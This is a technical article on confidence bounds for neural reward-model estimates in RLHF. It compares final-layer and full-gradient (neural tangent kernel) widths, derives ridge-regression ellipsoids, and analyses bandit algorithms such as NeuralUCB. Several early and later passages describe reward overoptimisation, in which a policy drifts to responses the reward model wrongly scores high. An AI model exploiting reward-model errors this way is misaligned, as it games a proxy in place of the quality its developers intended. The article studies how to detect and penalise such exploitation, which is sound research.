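# Final-layer and full-gradient confidence bounds for neural reward estimates

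## Reward estimates, confidence ellipsoids and the two choices of features

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models train the reward model on human choices between two responses, then use its scores in place of human judgement to train a second network, the policy, which writes the responses.

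A neural network's reward score is an estimate, and the size of its error varies from input to input. A confidence bound gives a distance from the estimate within which the true reward lies with a stated probability. One family of bounds measures how far a new input's features lie from those of the training data. Some methods use the inputs to the network's final layer as features, while others use the gradient of the score with respect to every weight in the network. Both use the same formula, which comes from linear regression.

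### Learning a reward from choices

Write x for a prompt together with a response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, split a reward model into two parts. All the layers before the last turn x into a vector e(x), the embedding, and the last layer multiplies the embedding by a weight vector w:

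r(x) = wᵀe(x)

The map from x to e(x) is the representation. It normally starts out as a pretrained language model, whereas w is new and is fitted only to the preference data.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Under it, the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

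A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better response, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. Training minimises the average of −log P over the recorded choices, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only differences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore recentred each of their reward models so that the starting policy's average score was zero. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, divide the gap by a noise scale, so an annotator's choice depends less on the difference in reward when the scale is larger.

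### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the score is the true reward X plus an independent error Z. Picking responses with high scores then picks for both. Gao and colleagues give the expected true reward of a response with score s, when X and Z are both normally distributed:

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, half of any advantage in score is error, so a response that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point better.

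Under this formula, the true reward keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues tested this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. But the large model's score, which stood for the true reward, rose and then fell, an effect they call overoptimisation. They concluded that either the errors violate the formula's assumptions or some further mechanism is at work.

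The assumptions fail if the size of the error varies between inputs. Suppose the true rewards in a pool of responses have variance 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar responses and 2 on unfamiliar ones. Nearly all of the highest scores will come from the unfamiliar group, where error accounts, on average, for four fifths of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean. A policy in training generates the responses being scored, so they need not stay familiar. Zhang, Ton and colleagues explain overoptimisation in roughly this way, saying that updates to the policy shift the distribution of responses away from the preference data and that the policy ends up exploiting states that the reward model wrongly scores high.

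Collecting more data improves the policy only slowly. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues prove that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is a cap on the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting point. The same form fits their experiments, which use up to 300,000 comparisons. Squaring the number of comparisons would raise the limit imposed by the data by only about 41%. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone will collect so many preferences that the location of the large errors stops mattering.

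### Optimism and pessimism

Most of the theory of these bounds was developed for the contextual bandit, a simplified decision problem. As Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) describe it in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, an algorithm receives a context in each round, picks one of several actions, and observes the reward of that action alone. Its regret is the total expected reward it loses compared with a rule that always picks the best action for the context. The algorithm needs to experiment, because if it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward it may never discover that a neglected action is better, but experimenting forever wastes reward on actions it already knows to be bad.

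An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm resolves the trade-off through optimism, adding the error bound to each estimate and taking the action with the highest sum. An action can have the highest sum because it is good or because little is known about it, and in the second case trying it supplies the missing data. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) analysed an algorithm of this kind for rewards that are linear in known features.

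Thompson sampling draws a reward function from the posterior distribution and takes the action with the highest reward under that draw. It therefore chooses each action, including uncertain ones, with the posterior probability that the action is best.

Optimising a policy against a fixed reward model calls for a lower confidence bound, which subtracts the error bound from the estimate instead of adding it. No human will label the new responses during the run, so an overrated response stays overrated. With the lower bound, a response scores well only if its estimated reward remains high after the subtraction. As Aouad and colleagues recount, Zhu and co-workers showed in 2023 that a policy trained on the plain maximum-likelihood reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses. Zhang, Ton and colleagues apply the pessimism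 to the policy as a whole, maximising the average reward under the least favourable w in a confidence region. This is milder than penalising every response separately, because no single w is the worst case for all responses.

### The confidence ellipsoid of a linear model

Both signs need the same error bound. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, derive it for a linear model in a few lines. Let φ be the feature vector of an input, and let the training labels be

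yᵢ = φᵢᵀw⋆ + εᵢ

where w⋆ is the unknown true weight vector and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Ridge regression picks the w that minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The solution is

ŵ = V⁻¹ Σ φᵢyᵢ, with V = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

V is the precision matrix. Each training example adds the outer product of its feature vector with itself, so V grows in the directions that the data cover and stays near λ in the others.

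Now put the formula for the labels into the solution and look at the error of a prediction at a new φ. It falls into two parts:

φᵀŵ − φᵀw⋆ = φᵀV⁻¹(Σ φᵢεᵢ) − λφᵀV⁻¹w⋆

The first part comes from noise in the labels, and the second from the penalty, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. Both contain φᵀV⁻¹, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality lets one pull out a common factor:

|φᵀŵ − φᵀw⋆| ≤ √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) · (N + √λ·B)

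Here N is the size of the noise sum Σ φᵢεᵢ, measured with the matrix V⁻¹, and B is an upper limit on the length of w⋆. The factor √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) is the width, which depends only on the new input and the training inputs.

What remains is to bound N, which nobody observes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, at every stage of data collection simultaneously, N is at most R√(2 log(√(det V / det λI) / δ)). Adding the penalty term gives the confidence radius:

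b = R√(2 log(√(det V / det λI) / δ)) + √λ·B

The error at φ is then at most b times the width. Equivalently, w⋆ lies in the ellipsoid of all w with (w − ŵ)ᵀV(w − ŵ) ≤ b². The upper and lower confidence bounds are the highest and lowest predictions over all w in this ellipsoid.

The textbook ellipsoid for least squares assumes inputs fixed in advance and independent, identically distributed noise. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that the ellipsoid is not valid without these assumptions. A bandit algorithm chooses each input based on earlier noisy rewards, so its inputs are not fixed in advance. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, lists three earlier papers that got this wrong. The same problem arises when developers collect preference data in rounds and each round's responses come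 from a policy trained on the previous round's data.

### A familiar and an unfamiliar direction

With two features and λ = 1, if 99 training examples have the feature vector (1, 0) and 3 have (0, 1), the precision matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. A new input at (1, 0) has width √(1/100) = 0.1, and one at (0, 1) has width √(1/4) = 0.5.

Let R = 0.5, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. The determinant of V is 400, so the radius is b = 0.5·√(2 log 400) + 1 ≈ 2.73. The error bound is about 0.27 in the familiar direction and 1.37 in the unfamiliar one. These are also the half-lengths of the ellipse along its two axes.

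Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.5 for the familiar input and 0.7 for the unfamiliar one. A policy that uses only these estimates picks the unfamiliar input. An exploring algorithm compares the upper bounds, 0.77 and 2.07, and picks the unfamiliar input by a wider margin. A cautious policy compares the lower bounds, 0.23 and −0.67, and picks the familiar input.

Adding 96 examples at (0, 1) brings the total to 99 in each direction and reduces the width in the second direction from 0.5 to 0.1. The radius rises from 2.73 to 2.95 because the determinant has grown, but the error bound, which reflects the uncertainty that more data removes, still falls from 1.37 to about 0.29.

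Extra examples do not reduce the noise in a single label, so a standard deviation of 0.5 stays at 0.5. This noise enters the bound through the multiplier R, and noisier labels make each example less informative. The bound does not cover the scatter of individual labels around the true reward. For example, annotators will split evenly between two equally good responses however many comparisons are collected, though more comparisons give stronger evidence that the split is even. Some methods estimate the noise along with the weights, as Riquelme and colleagues do by keeping a joint distribution over both for each action.

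Once the features are fixed, the width of the confidence bound does not depend on the labels, so it cannot show whether they are right on average, as the derivation assumes. If annotators systematically favour long answers, for example, a new long answer may closely resemble the training data and get a narrow bound, but that bound will reflect what the annotators prefer rather than the quality they were meant to judge.

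### The embedding or the gradient

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so the derivation requires a feature vector φ in which the reward is linear or nearly linear.

The embedding is the obvious candidate, since r(x) = wᵀe(x) is exactly linear in w. Setting φ = e(x) gives the final-layer width:

√(e(x)ᵀA⁻¹e(x)), with A = λI + Σ e(xᵢ)e(xᵢ)ᵀ

The formula treats the representation e as known, but e was learned from the same finite data. Other weights below the final layer might have fitted that data equally well and produced a different reward estimate for the new input. The formula does not include this representation uncertainty.

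The other candidate is the gradient feature g(x), the vector of derivatives of the predicted reward with respect to every trained weight θ. Each entry records how much the score of x would move if one weight moved slightly. For a toy network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w·a(ux), the embedding is the single number a(ux), while the gradient feature has two entries, a(ux) and w·a′(ux)·x. The full-gradient width is

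√(g(x)ᵀZ⁻¹g(x)), with Z = λI + Σ g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ

The reason this makes sense is the linearised network, the first-order Taylor approximation of the network around some setting of its weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

In this approximation, the unknown is the displacement θ − θ₀, the prediction is linear in it, and g(x) replaces φ. Every step of the ridge derivation then still holds. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, linearise around the random initial weights, though one can also linearise around the current ones. They also point out that if training changes only the final layer, the network and its linearisation are identical. So the embedding gives an exact linear model in the final-layer weights, while the gradient gives an approximate linear model in all the weights. Most disagreements about the two widths are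 about whether it is worse to leave out the other weights or to approximate the network.

The inner product g(x)ᵀg(x′) measures how similar two inputs are to the network: it is large when a small training step on one would move the score of the other a good deal. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this similarity, and the title of their paper is its name (NTK for short). In a real network the NTK depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues prove that it becomes fixed in the limit of infinitely many units per layer, and in that limit the linearised network describes training exactly. (That limit concerns the width of a network's layers, which has nothing to do with the width of a confidence bound.) The full-gradient width can be rewritten with the NTK alone:

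width² = (k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k) / λ

where k(x, x) is the new input's similarity to itself, k lists its similarities to the training inputs, and K holds those of the training inputs to one another. An input that resembles nothing in the training set keeps its full initial uncertainty, and each resemblance subtracts from it. The final-layer width obeys the same identity with e(x)ᵀe(x′) as the similarity.

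Among bandit algorithms, NeuralLinear and Neural-LinUCB use the embedding. NeuralLinear, described by Riquelme and colleagues, trains a network, discards its final-layer weights, fits a Bayesian linear regression on the embeddings, and draws Thompson samples from that regression. The regression updates with every new data point, but the network trains only occasionally, after which the algorithm recomputes all the embeddings. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) presents Neural-LinUCB, which replaces the sampling with an upper confidence bound and leaves old embeddings in the precision matrix unchanged. Zhang, Ton and colleagues apply the final-layer confidence width to reward models. Their precision matrix includes the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses as separate terms, although a Bradley-Terry label depends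 only on the difference between the two. A direction that both responses always share, such as a feature of the prompt, therefore counts as well covered even though the comparisons contain no information about it.

NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling use the gradient as features. NeuralUCB, introduced in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020), adds a bonus to the network's prediction equal to a radius times the full-gradient width, up to a scaling by the number of units per layer. It takes the gradients at the current weights, so its features change as the network learns. A simpler variant fixes them at the initial weights and is equivalent to ridge regression on the linearised network. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) draws a random reward for each action, using the squared width as the variance, so it does not need to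 sample the weights. *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits* (2021) presents this method as ordinary linear Thompson sampling with the gradient as the feature vector.

The drawback of using the full gradient is the size of Z, which has a row and a column for every weight in the network, while A has a row and a column for each entry of the embedding. Xu and colleagues give this as a main reason for using only the final layer. Intermediate designs also exist. For example, *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) brings gradient information into a final-layer model.

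## What a final-layer width leaves out

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists omitting representation uncertainty as a limitation of final-layer methods. To first order, the size of the omission has an exact formula, which comes from splitting the gradient feature into the part a final-layer method keeps and the part it drops.

### Splitting the gradient

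Let v stand for all the weights below the final layer. The derivative of the reward wᵀe(x) with respect to w is e(x) itself, and h(x) will denote the derivative with respect to v. The gradient feature then has two blocks:

g(x) = (e(x), h(x))

For a reward model with 7 billion weights and a 4,096-entry embedding, e(x) has 4,096 entries and h(x) has nearly 7 billion, one for each earlier weight. By the chain rule, h(x) = J(x)ᵀw, where J(x) holds the derivative of every embedding entry with respect to every earlier weight. So h(x) measures how the reward would change if the earlier weights shifted the embedding while the final weights stayed fixed.

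Inner products add up entry by entry, which gives

g(x)ᵀg(x′) = e(x)ᵀe(x′) + h(x)ᵀh(x′)

Mathematicians call this kind of similarity function a kernel. For any architecture, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the final-layer kernel plus a kernel for the earlier weights.

The kernel for the earlier weights is a sum of one term per weight matrix. If a layer multiplies its input z by a matrix W once per forward pass, and d is the derivative of the reward with respect to the layer's output, then the derivative with respect to W is the outer product of d and z. The layer therefore contributes (zᵀz′)(dᵀd′) to the similarity of x and x′. In the first layer, z is the raw input, so a difference between two inputs can remain in the gradient feature even if later layers remove it from the embedding.

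### The same split in an infinitely wide network

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, write out the limiting NTK of a fully connected network layer by layer. Let S_l be the similarity of two inputs' activations after l hidden layers, with S₀ = xᵀx′, and let D_l be the similarity of the slopes of the activation function in layer l. With L hidden layers, the kernel is

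Θ = S_L + S_{L−1}·D_L + S_{L−2}·D_{L−1}·D_L + … + S₀·D₁·…·D_L

S_L is the final-layer kernel. Each of the other terms belongs to one hidden layer and has the form just derived, the similarity of the layer's inputs times the similarity of the gradients backpropagated to it. Zhou and colleagues define the NeuralUCB kernel with a similar recursion, which multiplies the running total by the next D and adds the next S.

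For ReLU units, which output max(0, z), and inputs of length 1, every S and D equals 1 when x = x′. Each layer then contributes 1 to an input's similarity to itself, for a total of L + 1. In a network with ten hidden layers, the final layer therefore accounts for one eleventh of the variance that the full gradient assigns to an input before training.

Including the hidden layers' gradients also makes different inputs look less alike. With one hidden layer and two inputs at right angles, S₀ is zero and S₁ is 1/π, or about 0.32. As a fraction of an input's similarity to itself, the similarity between the two inputs is 0.32 under the final-layer kernel and 0.16 under the NTK. A training example at a right angle to a new input therefore reduces the uncertainty there by a smaller share when the full gradient is used as the features.

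*Tensor Programs II* (2020) shows that the limiting NTK is a sum over weight matrices and biases for a very general class of architectures, including those that reuse a matrix. The split therefore holds beyond simple feed-forward networks.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, call the contribution of the earlier layers missing variance. They studied deep ensembles, in which researchers train several copies of a network from different random weights and use the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. In a very wide network, the output before training has variance S_L across copies, but a Bayesian posterior based on the NTK requires a starting variance of Θ. He and colleagues therefore add to each copy a random function that training does not change. In the notation here, this function is h(x)ᵀu, where u is a random vector,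 and its variance is exactly the earlier layers' contribution. They prove that in the infinite-width limit the trained copies are samples from the posterior under the full NTK, and that these copies make more conservative predictions than ordinary ensembles do.

### Why the full-gradient width is never smaller

Let the columns of a matrix E be the embeddings of the training inputs, and let the columns of H be their h vectors. Write s_e for the final-layer width at a new input and s_g for the full-gradient width, with the same λ in both. Then

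λ·s_e² = min over c of |e − Ec|² + λ|c|²

λ·s_g² = min over c of |e − Ec|² + |h − Hc|² + λ|c|²

where c has one coefficient per training example. To check the formula for s_g, stack E on top of H to form a matrix G, so that the expression becomes |g − Gc|² + λ|c|². It is smallest at c = (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹Gᵀg, where its value is gᵀg − gᵀG(GᵀG + λI)⁻¹Gᵀg. This is λ times the kernel form of the squared width. The formula for s_e follows in the same way from E alone.

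Suppose we predict the new reward as a linear combination of the training labels, with the entries of c as coefficients. If the unknown displacements of the network's weights are independent with variance 1, and the label noise has variance λ, the expected squared error of this prediction in the linearised network is the expression minimised in the formula for s_g. The term |e − Ec|² is the error from not knowing the final weights, and λ|c|² is the error from noisy labels. The term |h − Hc|², which the final-layer formula lacks, is the error from not knowing the earlier weights. This error is the representation uncertainty to first order.

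For every c, the expression for s_g is at least as large as the one for s_e, because |h − Hc|² cannot be negative. Its minimum over c is therefore at least as large, so s_g ≥ s_e.

The same comparison shows how big the gap is. Let c_e be the best coefficients for the embedding alone and c_g the best for the whole gradient. Then

|h − Hc_g|² ≤ λ(s_g² − s_e²) ≤ |h − Hc_e|²

The two widths are equal if and only if the coefficients that best reproduce the new embedding also reproduce h perfectly. A final-layer method only requires the new input's embedding to be a plausible mixture of training embeddings, while a full-gradient method requires one set of coefficients to work for every layer.

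*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* contains a related theorem. Its method replaces h(x) with Me(x), a linear prediction of h from the embedding, where M is fitted by least squares on the training inputs. The resulting variance is never below that of an ordinary final-layer model, because the added block changes the prior on the final weights from I to I + MᵀM. The theorem covers only the part of h that the embedding predicts linearly, so two inputs with the same embedding still get the same width, however much their h vectors differ.

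The inequality s_g ≥ s_e also assumes that both widths use the same trained network, training inputs, λ and feature scaling, which published algorithms don't automatically do. Zhou and colleagues divide the outer products in their precision matrix by the number of units per layer, while Xu and colleagues use the embedding without this division in Neural-LinUCB. Multiplying all features by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 100, so equal values of λ can have quite different effects in the two algorithms. A bandit algorithm also collects its own data, so two algorithms with different widths will soon have different training sets.

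### One hidden unit

The smallest useful example is a network with one ReLU unit and two inputs:

f(x) = a·relu(wᵀx)

The pair of weights into the unit is w, and the final weight is a. Suppose training ends at w = (1, 0) and a = 1, with λ = 1 and a single training input, (1, 0). The embedding is wᵀx and h is ax when the unit is on, and both are zero when it is off.

| Input | Embedding e | Earlier block h | Final-layer width | Full-gradient width |
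|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 1.41 | 1.63 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | (1, 3) | 0.71 | 3.11 |
| (−1, 5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The input (1, 3) has the same embedding as the training input, so a final-layer method gives it the same width, √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. For the full gradient, the expression to minimise is

(1 − c)² + (1 − c)² + 9 + c²

The minimum is about 9.67, at c = 2/3, and its square root is 3.11. Of the 9.67, 9 comes from the weight on the second input coordinate, and no choice of c can reduce that part. That coordinate was zero in training, so any value of the weight fits the data equally well. Changing w from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) leaves the training prediction at 1 and raises the prediction for (1, 3) from 1 to 2.5.

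More data of the same kind sharpens the contrast. With 99 copies of the training input, the final-layer width falls to 0.10 for both (1, 0) and (1, 3). The full-gradient width also falls to 0.10 for the familiar input (1, 0), but it stays at 3.00 for the unfamiliar input (1, 3), where the missing term makes up nearly all of the uncertainty.

The projected features of *Richer Bayesian Last Layers* don't help in this example. With only one training input, the least-squares map from its embedding to its h vector is exact, but it also predicts h = (1, 0) for (1, 3). The corrected width is therefore 0.82, the same as for the training input. The paper bounds the error of its variance with two residuals, one on the training inputs and one on the test inputs, and argues that both should be small in practice because the eigenvalues of the NTK matrix fall rapidly. In the example, the training residual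 is 0 and the test residual is 3. Low-dimensional structure in the training set is thus weak evidence about inputs unlike the training inputs, where error bars are needed.

A reward model compares responses by their difference in reward, and a final-layer width can miss all of the uncertainty in that difference. The inputs (1, 3) and (1, 0) have the same embedding, so a final-layer method gives their reward gap a width of zero and treats their rewards as certainly equal. The full-gradient width of the gap is 3. If the earlier layers compute the same embedding for two responses in different ways, no tuning of the final layer can represent uncertainty about which is better.

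### When the extra term is worth having

A width's usefulness depends on how it compares across inputs rather than on its overall size. Xu and colleagues treat the coefficient in front of the width as a parameter that controls exploration, so if the full-gradient width were four times the final-layer width on every input, dividing its coefficient by four would produce identical decisions. Only the ranking of the widths matters for flagging the least familiar inputs. The ratios between widths also matter in a confidence bound, because it adds the width to an estimate.

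The two widths rank inputs in the same order if the kernel for the earlier weights is a constant q times the final-layer kernel. The full-gradient width with penalty (1 + q)λ then equals the final-layer width with penalty λ on every input. If h is another linear function of the embedding, the earlier layers add more variance in some embedding directions than in others, which can change the ranking of inputs that the data cover poorly. But once the data cover every embedding direction thoroughly, the prior hardly matters and the two widths converge.

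The two widths diverge when inputs with similar embeddings have different h vectors. In the table, the final-layer width ranks (2, 0) as less familiar than (1, 3), and (1, 3) as no less familiar than the training input. The full-gradient width ranks (1, 3) as far less familiar than (2, 0). Changing the coefficient on the final-layer width cannot make the rankings match, and a coefficient large enough to cover a plausible error at (1, 3) would also inflate the bound at every familiar input.

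Such cases seem most likely where the network has learned to discard information during training. A reward model may map a fluent answer with an unfamiliar kind of mistake to nearly the same embedding as a fluent correct answer, because it never had to separate the two to fit the training comparisons. Optimising a policy against the model's score pushes it towards answers like this, and a final-layer penalty would barely lower their scores.

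If the true reward does not depend on the second coordinate, however, 0.71 is a sensible width for (1, 3) and 3.11 is needlessly cautious. The training labels don't determine whether it does, so the better width depends on how much one trusted the weight (1, 0) beforehand. Using one λ for all weights assumes that the earlier weights are as uncertain as the final ones. This is a strange assumption for a reward model, because its earlier layers come from a pretrained language model and its final layer is new.

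One can relax it by penalising movement in the earlier weights ρ times as strongly, which divides the representation term by ρ:

λ·s² = min over c of |e − Ec|² + |h − Hc|²/ρ + λ|c|²

With ρ = 1, this gives the full-gradient widths of 0.82 for (1, 0) and 3.11 for (1, 3). With ρ = 100, they become 0.71 and 0.77. As ρ grows without limit, both approach the final-layer width. The final-layer method therefore assumes complete confidence in the representation, and intermediate values of ρ give widths between those of the two methods. Choosing a sensible ρ requires evidence of how often the representation fails, which the width formula cannot provide.

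The size of the gradient can also be misleading. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, study the full-gradient width in the search for the maximum of an unknown function. They note that far from the data, both the prediction and the width of a ReLU network change linearly with the input. An optimistic algorithm can then keep proposing points farther and farther away, without end if the search space has no boundary. They suggest bounding the search space and starting from randomly scattered points. Final-layer widths have the same problem. In the one-unit network, multiplying the input (1, 3) by 10 multiplies both the final-layer and full-gradient widths by 10. Zhou and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming that every input has length 1.

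Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) go further in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, arguing that the extra variance brings no practical benefit. They treat each kernel as defining a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and compare the probabilities that the two processes assign to the training labels. The negative logarithm of each probability contains a misfit term, which measures how badly the kernel fits the labels, and a log-determinant that grows with the kernel's variance. At equal λ and noise, adding the kernel of the earlier weights never increases the misfit term and never lowers the log-determinant. The combined kernel therefore gives the labels a higher probability only if the misfit term falls by more than the log-determinant rises.

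Wilson and colleagues find that, for randomly initialised networks in a limit where data and layers grow in proportion, the NTK has an advantage only when there are far more training examples than units per layer. In their experiments, training the network removed that advantage. They conclude that uncertainty arises from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

The smaller kernel's better score after training doesn't show that it gives the right width at an unfamiliar input. Wilson and colleagues centre each process on the trained network's own predictions, which already match the training labels. The fit term therefore goes to zero, as they report, and the scores differ only in the log-determinant. A smaller kernel scores better on that term by construction, and a kernel with almost no variance would score better still. Their measurements on held-out data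 bear more directly on the width at unfamiliar inputs.

### What both widths miss

Let another set of weights change the final weights by Δw and the embedding of x by Δe. The change in the reward is then exactly

(w + Δw)ᵀ(e + Δe) − wᵀe = Δwᵀe + wᵀΔe + ΔwᵀΔe

The final-layer width accounts only for Δwᵀe, so a regret proof for a final-layer method has to handle errors in the representation separately. The proof for Neural-LinUCB does this with an added bias term. The full-gradient width also accounts for wᵀΔe to first order. At that order, Δe is J times the change in the earlier weights, so wᵀΔe is the inner product of h with that change. Neither width includes the product ΔwᵀΔe or the nonlinear part of Δe.

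The product matters for features that the network has but doesn't use. Suppose one embedding entry crudely detects whether a cited source exists, and the final layer gives this entry zero weight. The reward's derivative with respect to the weights that compute the entry is then zero. The widths account for the possibility that the final layer should use the crude detector, but not that it should use a better one, which would require both blocks of weights to change together.

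The input (−1, 5) in the table is a more extreme case. The unit is off there, so small changes to any weight leave the prediction at 0, and both methods give a width of exactly zero. Yet w = (1, 1) fits the training input as well as w = (1, 0) and predicts a reward of 4. The unit switches on at (−1, 5) when the second weight exceeds 0.2, which has a probability of 42% if that weight has a standard normal distribution and the first stays at 1. With a width of zero, an optimistic algorithm would add no bonus and a pessimistic one no penalty. Large networks rarely have every unit off at once, but both widths still leave out the uncertainty from any units that are off for a given input.

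The linear approximation can also err in the other direction. At (1, 3), the network predicts relu(1 + 3w₂), where w₂ is the second weight into the unit. If w₂ is −1, the prediction is 0, but the linearisation around w₂ = 0 gives −2. So the lower half of the full-gradient interval contains rewards that the network cannot produce while a is positive.

Training an ensemble of networks from different random starting values would reveal some of what the widths leave out. Gradient descent on the input (1, 0) never changes w₂, because the derivative with respect to w₂ is zero there, so w₂ keeps its starting value. A run that starts with w₂ at 0 and another that starts with it at 1 can both fit the training label perfectly but predict 0 and 4, respectively, at (−1, 5).

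In the toy network, gradually changing a single weight turns one of these solutions into the other. Deep networks may end up with representations that no small change connects, and then the gradient at one solution provides little information about the predictions at another. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* makes a related criticism of the Laplace approximation, which is that the normal distribution it fits around one set of trained weights has only one peak. Extending the approximation from the final layer to every weight makes the distribution cover more directions but doesn't add a second peak.

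He and colleagues cite two competing explanations for why deep ensembles work so well. Fort and colleagues argue that ensembles explore different kinds of function, while Wilson and Izmailov argue that they approximate the Bayesian average over all plausible networks. Under either explanation, an ensemble could capture uncertainty that any single linearisation misses. Wilson and colleagues, who favour the final layer over the full gradient, still found deep ensembles the strongest method in their image experiments. But an ensemble captures this extra uncertainty only to the extent that its members differ, and reward models that start from the same pretrained network may share many blind spots.

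## What the proofs guarantee

Two steps in the ridge-regression proof of the confidence radius fail for a neural network, because the true reward need not be linear in the network's features and those features change during training. The proofs for NeuralUCB and Neural-LinUCB handle both problems by assuming a very wide network. The final-layer bound for reward models relies on the proof for Neural-LinUCB.

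### The NeuralUCB algorithm

Take T rounds with K actions each and a network with m units per layer. Zhou and colleagues start NeuralUCB from random weights θ₀ in which one half of the network cancels the other, so that the output is 0 for every input. In each round the algorithm computes an upper bound for every action,

U(x) = f(x; θ) + γ·√(g(x)ᵀZ⁻¹g(x) / m)

and takes the action with the highest one. It then adds g(x)g(x)ᵀ/m for that action to Z. Finally, it retrains the network from θ₀ by gradient descent, minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the distance from θ₀.

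The full formula for the radius γ is long, but most of it vanishes if the network is infinitely wide and fully trained. What remains is

γ = R√(log(det Z / det λI) − 2 log δ) + √λ·B

which is the radius from ridge regression, with R again the noise level and B a limit on the length of the true weight vector. The other terms cover unfinished training and the gap between the network and its linearisation.

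### Why a wide network makes the reward linear

Ridge regression needs a true weight vector, and an arbitrary reward function doesn't supply one. Zhou and colleagues construct a substitute. Over the whole run the algorithm sees TK inputs, one per action per round. If the network has more weights than that and the initial gradient features of the inputs are linearly independent, some displacement of the weights reproduces any list of TK rewards exactly:

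r(x) = g(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ⋆ − θ₀) for each of the TK inputs

The theorem ensures the independence by assuming that the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' NTK matrix is at least some λ₀ > 0. Zhou and colleagues call this assumption mild because it holds whenever no two inputs are parallel.

The vector θ⋆ is used only in the proof, and a network with those weights need not predict the true rewards. The theorem can therefore allow any bounded reward function, but a complicated one requires a large B. Specifically, B² must be at least 2 Σ rᵢ²/μᵢ, where μᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the NTK matrix and rᵢ is the component of the reward list along the corresponding eigenvector. B must therefore be large when the reward list has substantial components along eigenvectors with tiny eigenvalues. The construction applies only to inputs in the list.

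The regret bound follows from optimism. If the confidence bounds hold, the best action's reward is at most its own U, and the chosen action has the highest U. The chosen action's U exceeds its reward by at most 2γ times its width, so the regret in each round is at most that amount. Each choice enlarges Z and shrinks later widths in similar directions, so the squared widths sum over the run to a small multiple of log(det Z / det λI).

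### The width the proof needs

To guarantee that θ⋆ lies in the confidence ellipsoid, Zhou and colleagues require the width m to be at least a constant times T⁷L²¹(log m)³/λ⁷, where L is the number of layers. With 10,000 rounds, T⁷ is 10²⁸, and two layers contribute another factor of 2 million. At this width, γ still contains large corrections. The largest grows as T^(19/6)/m^(1/6), ignoring logarithms and depth, so keeping it below 1 requires a width of order T¹⁹, or 10⁷⁶ for 10,000 rounds. The regret theorem assumes only that the width exceeds some unspecified polynomial in T.

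The networks in their experiments had 20 units per layer on synthetic problems and 100 on real datasets. They concede in a footnote that the theoretical requirement is probably not tight.

The proof uses the network's width to keep the trained weights within 2√(T/(mλ)) of the initial weights θ₀. With λ = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, this limit is 2·10⁻¹² for a width of m = 10²⁸ and about 45 for a width of 20. The initial weight vector of the 20-unit network has a length of only about 6.5, so the limit is too loose to suggest that the network resembles its linearisation.

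The gradient features of a network that wide would also hardly change during training, so NeuralUCB and the simpler variant that fixes the features at θ₀ have comparable regret bounds. Zhou and colleagues expected NeuralUCB to do better in practice, and it did in their experiments, but the theorem cannot explain the advantage.

### Effective dimension

In a linear bandit, regret grows with the number of features. Here that number is the number of weights, which would make the bound useless. Zhou and colleagues replace it with the effective dimension,

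d̃ = Σ log(1 + μᵢ/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ)

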